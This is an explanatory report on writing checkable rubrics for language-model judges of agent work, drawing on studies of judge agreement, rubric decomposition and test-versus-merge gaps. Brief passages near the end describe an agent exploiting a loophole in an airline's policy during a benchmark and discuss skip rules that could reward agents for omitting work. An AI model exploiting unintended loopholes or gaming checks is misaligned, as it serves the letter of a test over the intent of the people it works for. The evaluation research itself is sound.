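| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

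In the last four rows, the judges matched the human label at least as well as one person matched the others, so a gap between the first two columns doesn't prove that the judges are bad. People's ratings vary a lot, so nobody can match them closely, while models' ratings vary less and match each other easily. On the essays, though, people agreed with each other reasonably well, and the judges agreed with them far less.

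### Conventions that the criterion doesn't state

On the essays, the judges were much harsher than the people. Of the human labels, 36% were level 4 or 5, but Jev and the three language models gave those levels no more than about 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same level as the human label only 14% of the time, compared with 51% for a human rater.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that are not in the criteria the judges read. For instance, the top level for grammar mentions native-like English. A judge that takes this literally will almost never give a learner the top level, but people who rate learners' essays may have understood it as "excellent for a learner". Support managers could have similar unwritten rules, such as forgiving an emoticon if the customer used one first.

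The evidence for this explanation is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They came up with it after looking at the judges' errors and haven't tested it by rewriting the criteria. It also doesn't fit the results of another model, Perplexity's Decider, which was given the same criteria and matched the essay labels 51% of the time, about as often as a person did. Nobody has explained why. Part of the judges' apparent harshness may come from rounding, because nearly half of the essay labels fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

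A judge can therefore apply a criterion exactly as written and still disagree with people. Running it again or adding a second judge would then only confirm that reading.

### Shared observations, different priorities

Judges that give steady verdicts still differ from each other. To find out why, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated what a judge notices in an answer from how much weight the judge gives it. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers and asked 21 judges to compare the answers in each pair, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity, correctness and detail.

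Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the separate qualities when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one case, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insightfulness found answer A more insightful. Yet eight of the 19 preferred one answer overall, and eleven preferred the other.

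To measure priorities, the researchers predicted each judge's overall choice from its answers on the separate qualities:

chance of choosing answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here each d records which answer the judge thought had more of a quality, each w is the weight of that quality, b is a general leaning towards one side, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the weights separately on two halves of the data gave nearly identical results for the same judge, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

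A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with other judges. For example, two judges might both find Anna's email warm, clear and informal, but consistently give opposite verdicts on whether it is "professional" because one gives more weight to formality.

Judges that chose different winners agreed less on the qualities that matter most, with only 64% agreement on factual accuracy and 66% on whether the final answer was correct. The averages leave out comparisons in which a judge changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. These comparisons are probably the hardest, so the true level of agreement may be lower.

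People showed a similar pattern in a small study. Seven raters looked at 21 pairs that the researchers had picked because the judges disagreed on them. The raters agreed on 93% of the separate qualities and 58% of the overall choices. Because of how the pairs were picked, these figures don't show how often people in general disagree for this reason.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's observations and fitted new weights to match the labels in each dataset. Every judge improved, and average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Part of the original disagreement therefore came from how the judges had weighted their observations. But the labels come from people, other models and benchmark answer keys, so the improvement isn't purely a gain in agreement with people.

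### How judges fill gaps in a rubric

Like the word "professional," a rubric with clear criteria can still lack a rule for weighing them against each other. If one email to Anna gives the date of the refund but is too long, and another is short but omits the date, the better email depends on whether completeness or brevity matters more.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for cases where the rubric doesn't settle which answer is better, but the judge picks a winner without stating the priority it used. To test for this, they created pairs of short answers to simple tasks, mostly arithmetic, with five pass-or-fail criteria such as correctness, completeness and brevity. A program could check every criterion, so the researchers knew when each answer beat the other on at least one.

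GPT-6.1-Sol judged 200 such conflicts, each in both orders. When the instructions didn't mention trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments. In 153 of the 176, it assessed all five criteria correctly, matching the program's findings. But in 119 it gave no reason for preferring one criterion to another.

When told that a conflict has no winner, GPT-6.1-Sol did not pick one in any of the 400 cases. The researchers changed the output format at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this result came from the rule.

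Smaller models didn't always follow the rule. Six open models received the results for each criterion directly, with no text to interpret, and were told not to count or weigh the criteria. They still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Some of these choices followed the order of the two answers. But in all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won more criteria, so the models were using the majority rule that the instructions forbade. In a further test with reasoning switched on, two of these models and a newer one broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

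A model can follow a rule perfectly and still disagree with people. Pan and colleagues also used 23 real pairs of answers in which, four people agreed, each answer was better than the other in some way. GPT-6.1-Sol had the explicit rule and applied it correctly to its own findings, yet it declared a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. It had assessed the answers' helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness differently from the four people, so it found no conflict.

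People differ from each other in the same way. In a test without a language model, the researchers took one person's scores on these three qualities and named a winner only if one answer scored higher on at least one quality and lower on none. The winner differed from that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When the researchers used the average scores of three other people instead, the winner differed from the first person's choice in 780 cases (28.8%).

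Cao and colleagues found that people mostly notice the same things and differ in their priorities. Pan and colleagues' result shows that people also differ in what they notice, at least when the qualities are as broad as "helpful". They counted only cases where the rule named a winner, so the qualities didn't conflict and people's priorities could hardly matter. A company that wants its judge to agree with people therefore has to decide which people it should agree with.

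### How often experts agree about professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how much experienced professionals agree about work in their own field. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years of experience. Other experts from the same occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, and each comparison took over an hour.

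On the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, two experts agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons in the experts' style, and it agreed with them 66% of the time.

The five-point gap may understate the model's shortfall, because a judge could agree with individual experts more than 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, suppose that experts split about 82 to 18 on every task. Two of them would then agree 71% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71, while a judge that always chose the majority's answer would agree with individual experts 82% of the time. If the experts were instead unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest, no judge could do better than 71%. The model is therefore between 5 and 16 points short of the best possible judge, depending on how the experts' disagreement is spread across tasks.

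Like MT-Bench, GDPval compares pieces of work without measuring whether any of them is good enough. The 66% figure comes from a model that OpenAI trained for this purpose, so an off-the-shelf judge might do worse. OpenAI calls the model experimental, doesn't provide its results for every task, and still recommends human experts.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

In all these comparisons, a judge's verdict counts as wrong whenever it differs from a person's. This may understate the judge's reliability on borderline work. The head of support might pass Anna's email and still think a colleague could reasonably fail it.

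*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forced choice, where a reviewer must answer yes or no, hides cases where the reviewer considers both answers reasonable. Reviewers can instead be asked for a response set, which contains every answer they consider reasonable ("yes", "no" or both).

The difference can change which judge a company picks. Suppose the support managers think that 20 of 100 emails are clearly professional, 20 are clearly unprofessional, and 60 could go either way. When the managers have to choose, they pass 90% of the borderline emails. The company tests two judges:

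- Judge A is right about all 40 clear emails, but passes only 10% of the borderline ones.
- Judge B is wrong about 8 of the 40 clear emails, but passes 90% of the borderline ones, like the managers.

If the choices on borderline emails are otherwise random, judge A matches the managers on 18% of them, or about 11 emails, so its overall agreement is 40 + 11 = 51%. Judge B matches them on 82%, or about 49 emails, so its overall agreement is 32 + 49 = 81%. Judge B looks far better, but it gave eight verdicts that the managers would call unreasonable, while judge A gave none. If the company only cares about avoiding clear mistakes, choosing by overall agreement gives it the wrong judge.

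Guerdan and colleagues write the general relationship as

O = F(Eθ),

where θ is the share of reviewers who hold each response set, E describes their slips of attention, F describes how they choose when several answers seem reasonable, and O is the share who end up giving each answer. The usual human label comes from O. But two groups with the same θ can produce quite different labels if they have different habits for borderline cases.

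They tested the effect with five commercial models that judged whether text was "toxic", using a public collection of online comments. The judge that ranked best under the usual methods performed 34% worse than the judge they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. The test covered only one dataset and one criterion, and the size of the effect probably depends on how many cases are borderline. Their calculation also assumes that all reviewers make slips and settle borderline cases at the same rates, which seems doubtful for a panel that includes a bank's complaints manager and the head of support at a clothes shop.

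## What makes a criterion checkable by an outside reviewer?

A criterion is checkable if outside reviewers would reach the same verdict on the same work. An outside reviewer is a competent person who took no part in setting or doing the task and has only the criterion's text and the evidence it names. A language model judge is in a similar position, and so is an auditor who reads a company's scores a year later. A support manager who isn't sure what "the message is professional" means can ask the colleague who wrote it, but the judge and the auditor usually can't.

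Software engineers had to deal with vague criteria long before language models. When a customer and a supplier read a requirement differently, they end up arguing about whether the supplier has delivered what the customer paid for.

### Verifiable requirements in software

*Recommended Practice for Software Requirements Specifications*, published by the engineering association IEEE (1998), calls a requirement verifiable if, and only if, there is "some finite cost-effective process" by which a person or machine can check that the product meets it. The check has to end and be affordable. Looking up Anna's refund in the payment system easily meets both conditions. Phoning every customer to ask whether the money arrived would also give an answer, but few companies would pay for it.

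A checkable criterion needs clear wording and a way to find out whether it has been met. IEEE lists "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen" as unverifiable because nobody can define "well", "good" or "usually". It also rejects "the program shall never enter an infinite loop", although every word of that is clear. A tester can watch a program run for a day and still not know whether it would have stopped the next day.

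IEEE's example of a verifiable requirement is that the program produces its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds 100% of the time. This is far better than "works well", but it doesn't specify how many events to time or how busy the computer should be. A tester who times ten events on an idle machine may pass a program that another tester fails after timing ten thousand on a busy one. No number of tests can prove the 100% requirement, either. Criteria about a single piece of agent work mostly avoid this problem because the transcript is finite. A reviewer can read all of it and confirm that the agent didn't issue a refund before checking eligibility, but can't conclude that the agent will never do so in other cases.

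IEEE advises removing or revising a requirement if nobody can devise a way to check it. It also recommends that an independent party review the text for ambiguity, since the people who write requirements and the people who use them often have different backgrounds. In 2011, IEEE replaced the standard containing this advice with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. The current edition, from IEEE (2018) and two international standards bodies, also defines what makes up a good requirement.

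NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, lists words that make a requirement unverifiable, such as "adequate", "appropriate", "user-friendly", "clearly" and other words ending in "-ly". Several criteria from earlier sections contain such words, including the three items with "appropriate" or "appropriately" on the medical schools' P-MEX form and "Resolution was clearly explained" from Anthropic's invented test of a refund agent. The list is only a rough guide, because a criterion such as "The monthly statement shows the refund" contains an "-ly" word but is easy to check.

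### Two experts, one verdict

Anthropic's test for a good task is whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. It applies the same standard to the criteria a judge uses. This test is easier to try than IEEE's definition, because a company only has to give two people the same work and compare their verdicts.

However, experts can agree for reasons other than good wording. Two complaints managers from the same bank might both fail Anna's email because the bank taught them to avoid emoticons. Two reviewers who pass almost every email will often agree by chance. The test is more convincing when the experts come from different organisations, neither can ask the author anything, and some of the emails only just pass or fail.

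Anthropic also wants the task description to make clear everything that the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, found a case where it didn't. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail just for saving the script somewhere else. That verdict would be unfair even if two experts who knew the expected location agreed on it.

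Peng and colleagues applied a similar standard when they built RuVerBench. They kept a criterion only if a person could give it a reproducible yes or no from the task and the output alone. After an audit of 300 criteria from existing benchmarks, they removed those that

- asked for a subjective preference
- depended on outside information that was missing
- joined several independent conditions
- could not be answered from the available evidence.

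Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" when the task specifies no source or date. They would have kept that requirement if the task had specified either one.

Most companies would probably lose more than 6% of their criteria this way, because RuVerBench drew on published benchmarks whose rubrics people had already carefully written and checked. Even after this filtering, the two groups of annotators gave different answers on nearly one pair in ten, so outside reviewers can disagree about a well-written criterion, for instance when one of them overlooks something in a long transcript.

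### Six conditions

These sources suggest six conditions a criterion must meet before an outside reviewer can check it. The examples come from the refund case.

| Condition | A criterion that fails it | A repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| It makes one claim | "The message confirms the refund and explains what happened to the order" | Two criteria: "The message says that the company has refunded $42" and "The message gives a reason why the order did not arrive" |
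| It names evidence that the reviewer can open | "The customer got her money back" | "The payment system shows refunds totalling $42 for this order, none of them failed or cancelled" |
| It states a threshold | "The agent replied promptly" | "The agent replied no more than four hours after the complaint arrived, by the ticket system's clock" |
| It fixes a date or version | "The refund is within the current limit" | "The refund is no larger than the limit in the refund policy dated 1 September 2026" |
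| It has a rule for when it does not apply | "The message names the policy rule behind the refusal" | The same criterion, with "Skip if the company granted the refund" |
| It needs no knowledge that only the author has | "The agent handled the missing order in the usual way" | "The agent opened the courier's tracking page before it issued the refund" |

A criterion is easier to check when it makes only one claim. Suppose a criterion requires a message to confirm the refund and explain what happened to the order. If the message only confirms the refund, one reviewer may answer yes because the main point is there, and another may answer no. Judges often err by answering yes, as they did on RuVerBench. But not every two-part criterion needs splitting. "A refund of $42 for this order" contains an amount and an order, and Anna needs both to be right. Splitting helps when the company would respond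 differently depending on which part failed.

**Named evidence.** The criterion used so far, "a refund of $42 is recorded in the payment system", names its evidence, but outside reviewers could still disagree about whether it is met by two payments of $21, a refund on somebody else's order, or a payment that the bank rejected. The repaired version settles all three cases. Nowicki and Bhat advise defining what counts as proof without prescribing the command that finds it. If the rubric names a command the grader doesn't have, the check may never run, and nobody notices.

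A criterion with a threshold should make clear whether meeting it exactly is enough. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found several tasks in its own benchmark in which agents were instructed to reach a stated score but passed only if they exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it. The words "at least" or "more than" would have prevented this.

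A checkable criterion includes a date or version, because words such as "current" and "latest" refer to different things over time. A reviewer in November could fail an agent that correctly applied the September policy because the reviewer opened the newer one.

Authors find it hard to notice when a criterion leaves out information the reviewer needs, because they already know it. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) gives the example "uses the SDK correctly", where an SDK is a kit of code for building on a company's product. (AX stands for "agent experience", meaning how well coding agents work with a company's technology.) The criterion seems complete to somebody who knows the correct usage. But the judge probably has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model that wrote the code, so it may accept code that doesn't work. Microsoft says a small judge with detailed criteria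 can match a leading model with vague ones, but gives no figures.

A criterion can meet all six conditions and still be too hard for a particular judge. Microsoft wanted to check whether generated projects used the latest versions of its software packages. Its small judge model found the version numbers but could not compare them reliably, no matter how Microsoft worded the criterion. Microsoft therefore had the judge report the version and used a program to do the comparison.

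Detailed wording doesn't guarantee that a criterion meets the conditions, either. Microsoft replaces "the code should use proper error handling" with a requirement that every call to an outside service catch errors and distinguish network errors from application errors. The program must retry after a network error, waiting longer each time, and must pass on an application error with its original error code. Microsoft expects two reviewers to agree because, in its view, nothing is left to interpret. But the new criterion makes several claims, and a program might satisfy only some of them. A reviewer also has to decide whether a "temporarily unavailable" response from the outside service counts as a network error.

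Some instructions apply to every criterion, so the rubric can state them once at the top. Peng and colleagues told their annotators to accept a clear paraphrase unless the criterion demanded exact words, to add no requirements of their own, and to judge what the agent did instead of what it planned to do. Under the last instruction, writing "I will now refund the $42" doesn't count as issuing the refund.

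### Pass, fail and skip

Microsoft recommends writing each criterion as a short check with three possible results. One of its examples concerns API keys, the passwords that programs use to access each other's services:

- **Skipped:** the application does not use API keys.
- **Passes:** the keys come from environment variables, from configuration files kept out of version control, or from a secrets manager.
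- **Fails:** the keys appear as text in the source code.

The skip rule exists because agents solve the same task in different ways. If a criterion asks whether the login code is secure and the agent wrote no login code, a judge that must answer yes or no has nothing to assess, and its answer may change from one run to the next. Microsoft warns against skipping too often because that leaves too little data. A judge should skip a check when it would be meaningless, not just because it is difficult.

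The example also shows how hard it is to cover every case. Suppose that the keys are in a configuration file, and that the developer has put this file under version control, where everyone with access to the project can read it. This matches neither the pass condition nor the fail condition. Defining only one of the two in detail and giving the other as "anything else" would avoid the gap. In the refund case, a check on the arrival date could read:

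- **Skipped:** the company refused the refund.
- **Passes:** the message names a day or date by which the money should arrive.
- **Fails:** anything else, including a case with no message.

The last line matters because a careless skip rule can reward an agent for doing less. If the judge skipped the check whenever there was no message, an agent that never wrote to Anna would avoid a fail. The same could happen with Microsoft's login code if the task required a login and the agent left it out. The skip rule should therefore depend on the task's circumstances. If it has to depend on what the agent produced, another criterion must check whether the agent left out required work.

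Skipping a criterion is also different from not knowing the answer. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. If the payment system is offline when the judge tries to open it, the refund criterion still applies to Anna's case, but nobody can answer it yet. If the payment system is working and shows no refund, the answer is no.

### An exact rubric at work

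Nowicki and Bhat's example, the research brief with citations, shows how much an exact rubric can add to a loose request. They asked an agent to write about the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States, and listed seven topics. The agent received only the list. The grader received a rubric that defined sufficient coverage of each topic, as in these four cases:

| Topic in the request | What the rubric required |
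|---|---|
| Capex range | A range in dollars for the installed cost of one charging stall or station |
| Demand charges (fees based on a site's peak power use) | A figure in dollars per kilowatt, or a percentage of operating costs |
| Utilization breakeven | A percentage of use, or an amount of energy per day |
| Named-operator economics | The net income or loss from a charging company's "most recent 10-K or 10-Q", cited to the filing itself |

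A 10-K is the annual report that a listed American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a 10-Q is the quarterly one. The grader had to check every link and quotation and decide whether each quotation supported its claim. The rubric ruled out copies of a cited page on other sites, because otherwise an agent could replace a dead link with a repost.

The grader rejected the work twice before passing it:

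1. The draft covered five of the seven topics. It described demand charges without giving a figure, and it took a quarterly loss for the charging company EVgo from a news site.
2. The first revision gave a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt, or $9,600 a month for a 480-kilowatt station. It also gave EVgo's net loss for 2024 as $126.7 million, with a link to the SEC's website. But the linked document was a press release that EVgo had attached to a different kind of filing, so the grader rejected it.
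3. The second revision cited EVgo's 10-K for 2024, and the grader passed all seven topics and all six sources.

The whole run took about 13 minutes. Nowicki and Bhat credit both rejections to the rubric, because they think the earlier versions would have passed if judged only on the wording of the request. That is plausible, but they didn't run the loop with a loose rubric for comparison. The second rejection changed less than the first, since it led to a better source but left the loss figure at $126.7 million.

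The agent could meet the requirements hidden from it only because the grader's feedback revealed them. In a single-attempt test, failing an agent for citing a press release would go against Anthropic's advice that the task should make clear everything the grader checks.

### A clause that the judge missed

The rubric required the operator's most recent 10-K or 10-Q, and the 10-K for 2024 was out of date by the time of the run, shortly after 1 a.m. UTC on 6 May 2026. EVgo (2026) had published its full-year results for 2025 in a press release on 3 March. A quarterly report from EVgo (2026) dated 5 May refers to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025, so that filing was also out before the run. The brief's figure was therefore at least a year out of date, and the judge gave a false pass.

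The judge's explanations suggest how this happened. When it rejected the press release, it restated the criterion as a net income or loss from a 10-K or 10-Q, cited to the filing itself, and left out "most recent". Its final explanation mentions the company, the amount, the year and the source, but not whether a later filing existed, so the judge probably never checked. The agent had no reason to correct the mistake, because "most recent" appeared only in the rubric.

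The criterion would probably pass the two-expert test, since two accountants would each look up EVgo's latest filing and agree that the brief had used an old one. But it fails three of the six conditions. It combines the type of figure, the type of filing, its date and the citation in one sentence, so a judge can confirm most of them and overlook the rest. It also doesn't say "most recent" as of what date, or where the judge should look. A separate criterion would make the check harder to skip, because a missing date would show that the judge hadn't done it: "The filing is the operator's latest 10-K or 10-Q on the day of the run. Open the company's list of filings on the SEC's website and state the date of the latest one."

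The judge also graded the quotation from the 10-K leniently. The rubric's criterion was whether the quoted passage supported the claim, but the passage is only a table heading. It gives the name of the statement and the years covered, but does not give the net loss. The table itself presumably does, so some reviewers would accept the source anyway.

This single published run can't show how often judges miss part of a criterion. But Nowicki and Bhat present the rubric as a model of careful writing and say the final brief meets every item on it.

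Vague wording can appear in official examples too. In its documentation for Outcomes, Anthropic tells developers to write "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" instead of "The data looks good". The sample rubric just below, for a valuation of Costco, requires growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable". A reviewer can check whether the spreadsheet states the assumptions, but two analysts may disagree about whether 9% annual growth is reasonable for Costco, and the rubric gives them no way to settle it.

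Another line in the same rubric is easier to check. It caps growth after the forecast period at the long-term growth rate of the economy, so a reviewer needs only an agreed forecast of that rate. The author could set a similar limit for the earlier years: "No year's assumed growth is more than two percentage points above Costco's highest growth in the last five fiscal years, unless the spreadsheet cites a source for it." The two-point margin is arbitrary, but everyone can see it and object to it.

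### Rewriting "the message is professional"

For the refund email, the company first has to decide what it means by "professional". Anthropic suggests giving Claude an example of good work, asking what makes it good, and turning the analysis into criteria. The company could do this with emails its managers admire. Microsoft is more cautious about having a model write criteria, because a model that doesn't know the company's product will produce checks that only sound plausible. It wants a person to write or at least review the criteria when the technology is proprietary. The same applies to a house style that only the managers know.

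Suppose the company settles on five criteria. The judge checks them against the email as sent, the customer's earlier messages and the name on her account. It skips the first two criteria if the company refused the refund.

| Criterion | Verdict on Anna's email | Meaning of "professional" it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The email says that the company has refunded $42 | Yes | Competent |
| The email names a day or date by which the money should arrive | Yes ("by Friday") | Competent |
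| The email says sorry for the missing order or for the charge | Yes | Courteous |
| The email addresses the customer by name, spelled as it is on her account | Yes | Courteous |
| The email contains no emoji or emoticon, unless the customer used one first | No, if Anna used none | Formal |

The bank's complaints manager and the head of support at the clothes shop disagreed about whether this email was professional, but they would now give the same five answers. The head of support might still think the rule about emoticons is silly, but she can see that the email breaks it. Their disagreement is now about the rubric, and the company can settle it once instead of leaving it to each reviewer. The editor no longer needs the style guide, because the criteria include the part that matters here.

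The five verdicts also show the company what to change. It can instruct the agent to leave out emoticons, whereas a verdict of "not professional" might have led to a rewrite of the whole email.

But the criteria don't capture everything that people mean by "professional". This email passes all five:

> Dear Anna, We are sorry that your order did not arrive, as you have now told us three times. We have refunded $42, which should reach your account by Friday. Perhaps a shop nearer home would suit you better.

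Almost anyone would call it unprofessional. The company could add the criterion "the email does not criticise the customer", but a reviewer would have to decide whether "as you have now told us three times" is a criticism or just a fact. A ban on mentioning how often she wrote would catch this sentence but miss other sarcastic ones, and it would fail an email that sincerely apologised for making her write three times.

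Tone is hard to rewrite as a checkable criterion. Whether the email treats Anna with respect depends on the whole email and on what has happened to her, and the same words can be kind in one case and insulting in another. The company can still add "The email treats the customer with respect" as a sixth criterion, ask a judge or a panel of customers to assess it, and record the result separately. Reviewers would agree about the sarcastic email but sometimes disagree about milder ones, so the company shouldn't combine these verdicts with those on the other five criteria as if they were equally settled.

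## What is gained and lost when a vague criterion is made precise?

The company's five checks on the refund email covered most of what "professional" meant, but they let a sarcastic email through. Some people who design tests for agents would respond by splitting the quality into more small yes-or-no checks until little is left to interpret. Others would show the email to someone experienced and ask whether it is good.

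### The case for small checks

The main advantage of splitting "professional" into the five email checks is that reviewers who had disagreed about the word would give the same answers, and the company would learn what to fix. A manager who thinks a check is wrong can also argue for changing its wording, which she can't do with a bare score for professionalism.

Anthropic recommends grading each dimension of a task with its own structured rubric and a separate judge. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides grading much more finely. This benchmark for agents that write research reports has 101 requests, each with 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593. One expert drafted a request and its criteria, a second helped revise them, and a third reviewed the result independently.

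Many of the criteria cover things the user didn't ask for but a well-informed reader would expect. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects. So a list of checks can reward more than literal obedience to the request, because its author can write down much of what "thorough" means in a particular case. Even the leading agents scored below 68%, mainly because they missed these unstated points or reasoned poorly about what they had found.

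This took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours for each request and a little over an hour for each criterion.

### The case for judging the whole

A list contains only what its author thought of. Suppose the company reacts to the sarcastic email by banning two things, remarks about how often the customer wrote and suggestions that she shop elsewhere. The agent could still send this:

> Dear Anna, We have refunded the $42 that evidently means so much to you. It should reach your account by Friday. We are sorry that your order went missing, and we hope you can now find something else to worry about.

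The email passes all five checks and breaks neither ban, but the head of support would have rejected it immediately. The company could add a third ban, but there are countless ways to insult a customer.

Splitting a criterion into separate checks also ignores how the parts affect one another. A reader takes in the apology, the refund and the last sentence together, and the last sentence changes how the apology sounds, which a check on the apology alone will miss.

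People who hold this view would leave such questions to experts, or show the experts two emails and ask which one they would rather send, so that nobody has to define exactly what counts as "professional". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points to GDPval, where trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole, and calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". It takes more time, and its verdicts are less consistent because GDPval's experts often disagree.

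### RAND's comparison of five ways to grade

If splitting made a judge more accurate, its scores should move closer to those of experts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading with a rubric:

- **Single rubric.** The judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, adding a role for the judge, decision rules and examples.
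- **List of items.** The judge answers yes or no to each required element in a separate call, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Decomposition.** A model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria. An algorithm then chooses their weights to fit the scores of a set of artificial examples.
- **DSPy**, short for "declarative self-improving Python". This software rewrites the instructions repeatedly to reduce the judge's error on artificial examples.

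RAND tested the methods on school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and transcripts of agents ordering DNA from a supplier. Experts had already scored all of this work on numerical scales. The table gives the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, averaged here over five judge models. Lower is better, and a dash means RAND didn't test the method on that material.

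| Material | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12.9% | 13.5% | – | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 11.9% | 45.4% | – | 25.7% | 20.5% |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | – | 21.5% |
| DNA orders | 5.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | – | 19.0% |

The single rubric did best on three of the four, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. On the fourth, the biology answers, the list of items helped the three smaller models, while the two larger ones did slightly worse with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% with the list, perhaps because smaller models struggle with many criteria at once. Dev and colleagues caution that the list's advantage may be due to chance.

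RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric on stronger models with the same kind of prompt on weaker ones. It therefore mostly shows the benefit of a better judge model, and doesn't compare the five methods with each other.

The way people graded the responses helps explain why decomposition failed on the harmful requests. They answered something close to a single question, whether the chatbot did the harmful thing. Decomposition replaced that question with nine subcriteria, which probably brought in considerations the people had ignored, and GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. For the biology answers, by contrast, the experts had written a list of required items for each question, so grading item by item followed their own method.

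The two methods that rewrote the instructions sometimes failed badly. On the DNA orders, four of the five judges had the same 18.8% error with DSPy, which suggests they were giving nearly the same scores whatever the transcript contained. Dev and colleagues suspect DSPy fitted the artificial examples too closely.

These results are good evidence against having a model split a whole judgment into parts and expecting them to add up to the original, but much weaker evidence against checks that experts write separately from the start. RAND also measured only how closely the judges matched the experts' scores, while the main arguments for splitting are that it makes verdicts repeatable and failures traceable. (Repeatability isn't guaranteed, since the two judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested disagreed on 21.5% of the small criteria.) RAND's five judges are all older models without extended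 reasoning, so the ranking of methods could be different today.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming provides the best evidence of what precise checks miss. A test that runs the code gives an exact yes or no. A project's maintainers also judge a proposed change as a whole when they decide whether to merge it into the project's code.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all the human-written tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its proposed code changes (patches) and judged none fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to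 fix such a patch, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

Four patches is a small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrected both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an agent receives a description of a fault and passes if its patch satisfies hidden tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

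Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor style, some broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't solve the problem. So the tests missed some plain failures as well as matters of taste.

The same study shows how unreliable a whole judgment can be. METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the models' results by the same figure:

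adjusted merge rate = share of patches the maintainers accept / 0.68.

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches from models as often as they reject good patches from people.

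Asking more people would reduce the noise only slowly. If three such maintainers decided independently, a majority would accept a good patch 76% of the time.

Much of the noise seems to come from the final yes-or-no decision. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being fit to merge. When METR applied that lower threshold to both human and model patches, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, so strictness about the last details can't explain the gap.

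METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

Real merge decisions are also a poor measure of an agent's own performance. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which manually inspected 717 changes proposed by coding agents, notes that maintainers may reject a change because of workflow constraints, and that people may have contributed to accepted changes to varying degrees.

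### Precise checks that fail good work

A check can consistently give the same wrong verdict, as strict number matching did in CORE-Bench. That was only one reason for Claude Opus 4.5's early score of 42%. Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved random variation that made the expected result impossible to reproduce exactly.

Anthropic gives another example from τ2-bench, which simulates customer service. Opus 4.5 was handling a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might disagree, since it presumably didn't intend the loophole. The fixed check determined the result before anyone had noticed this conflict, whereas a person reading the transcript could have considered whose interests should come first.

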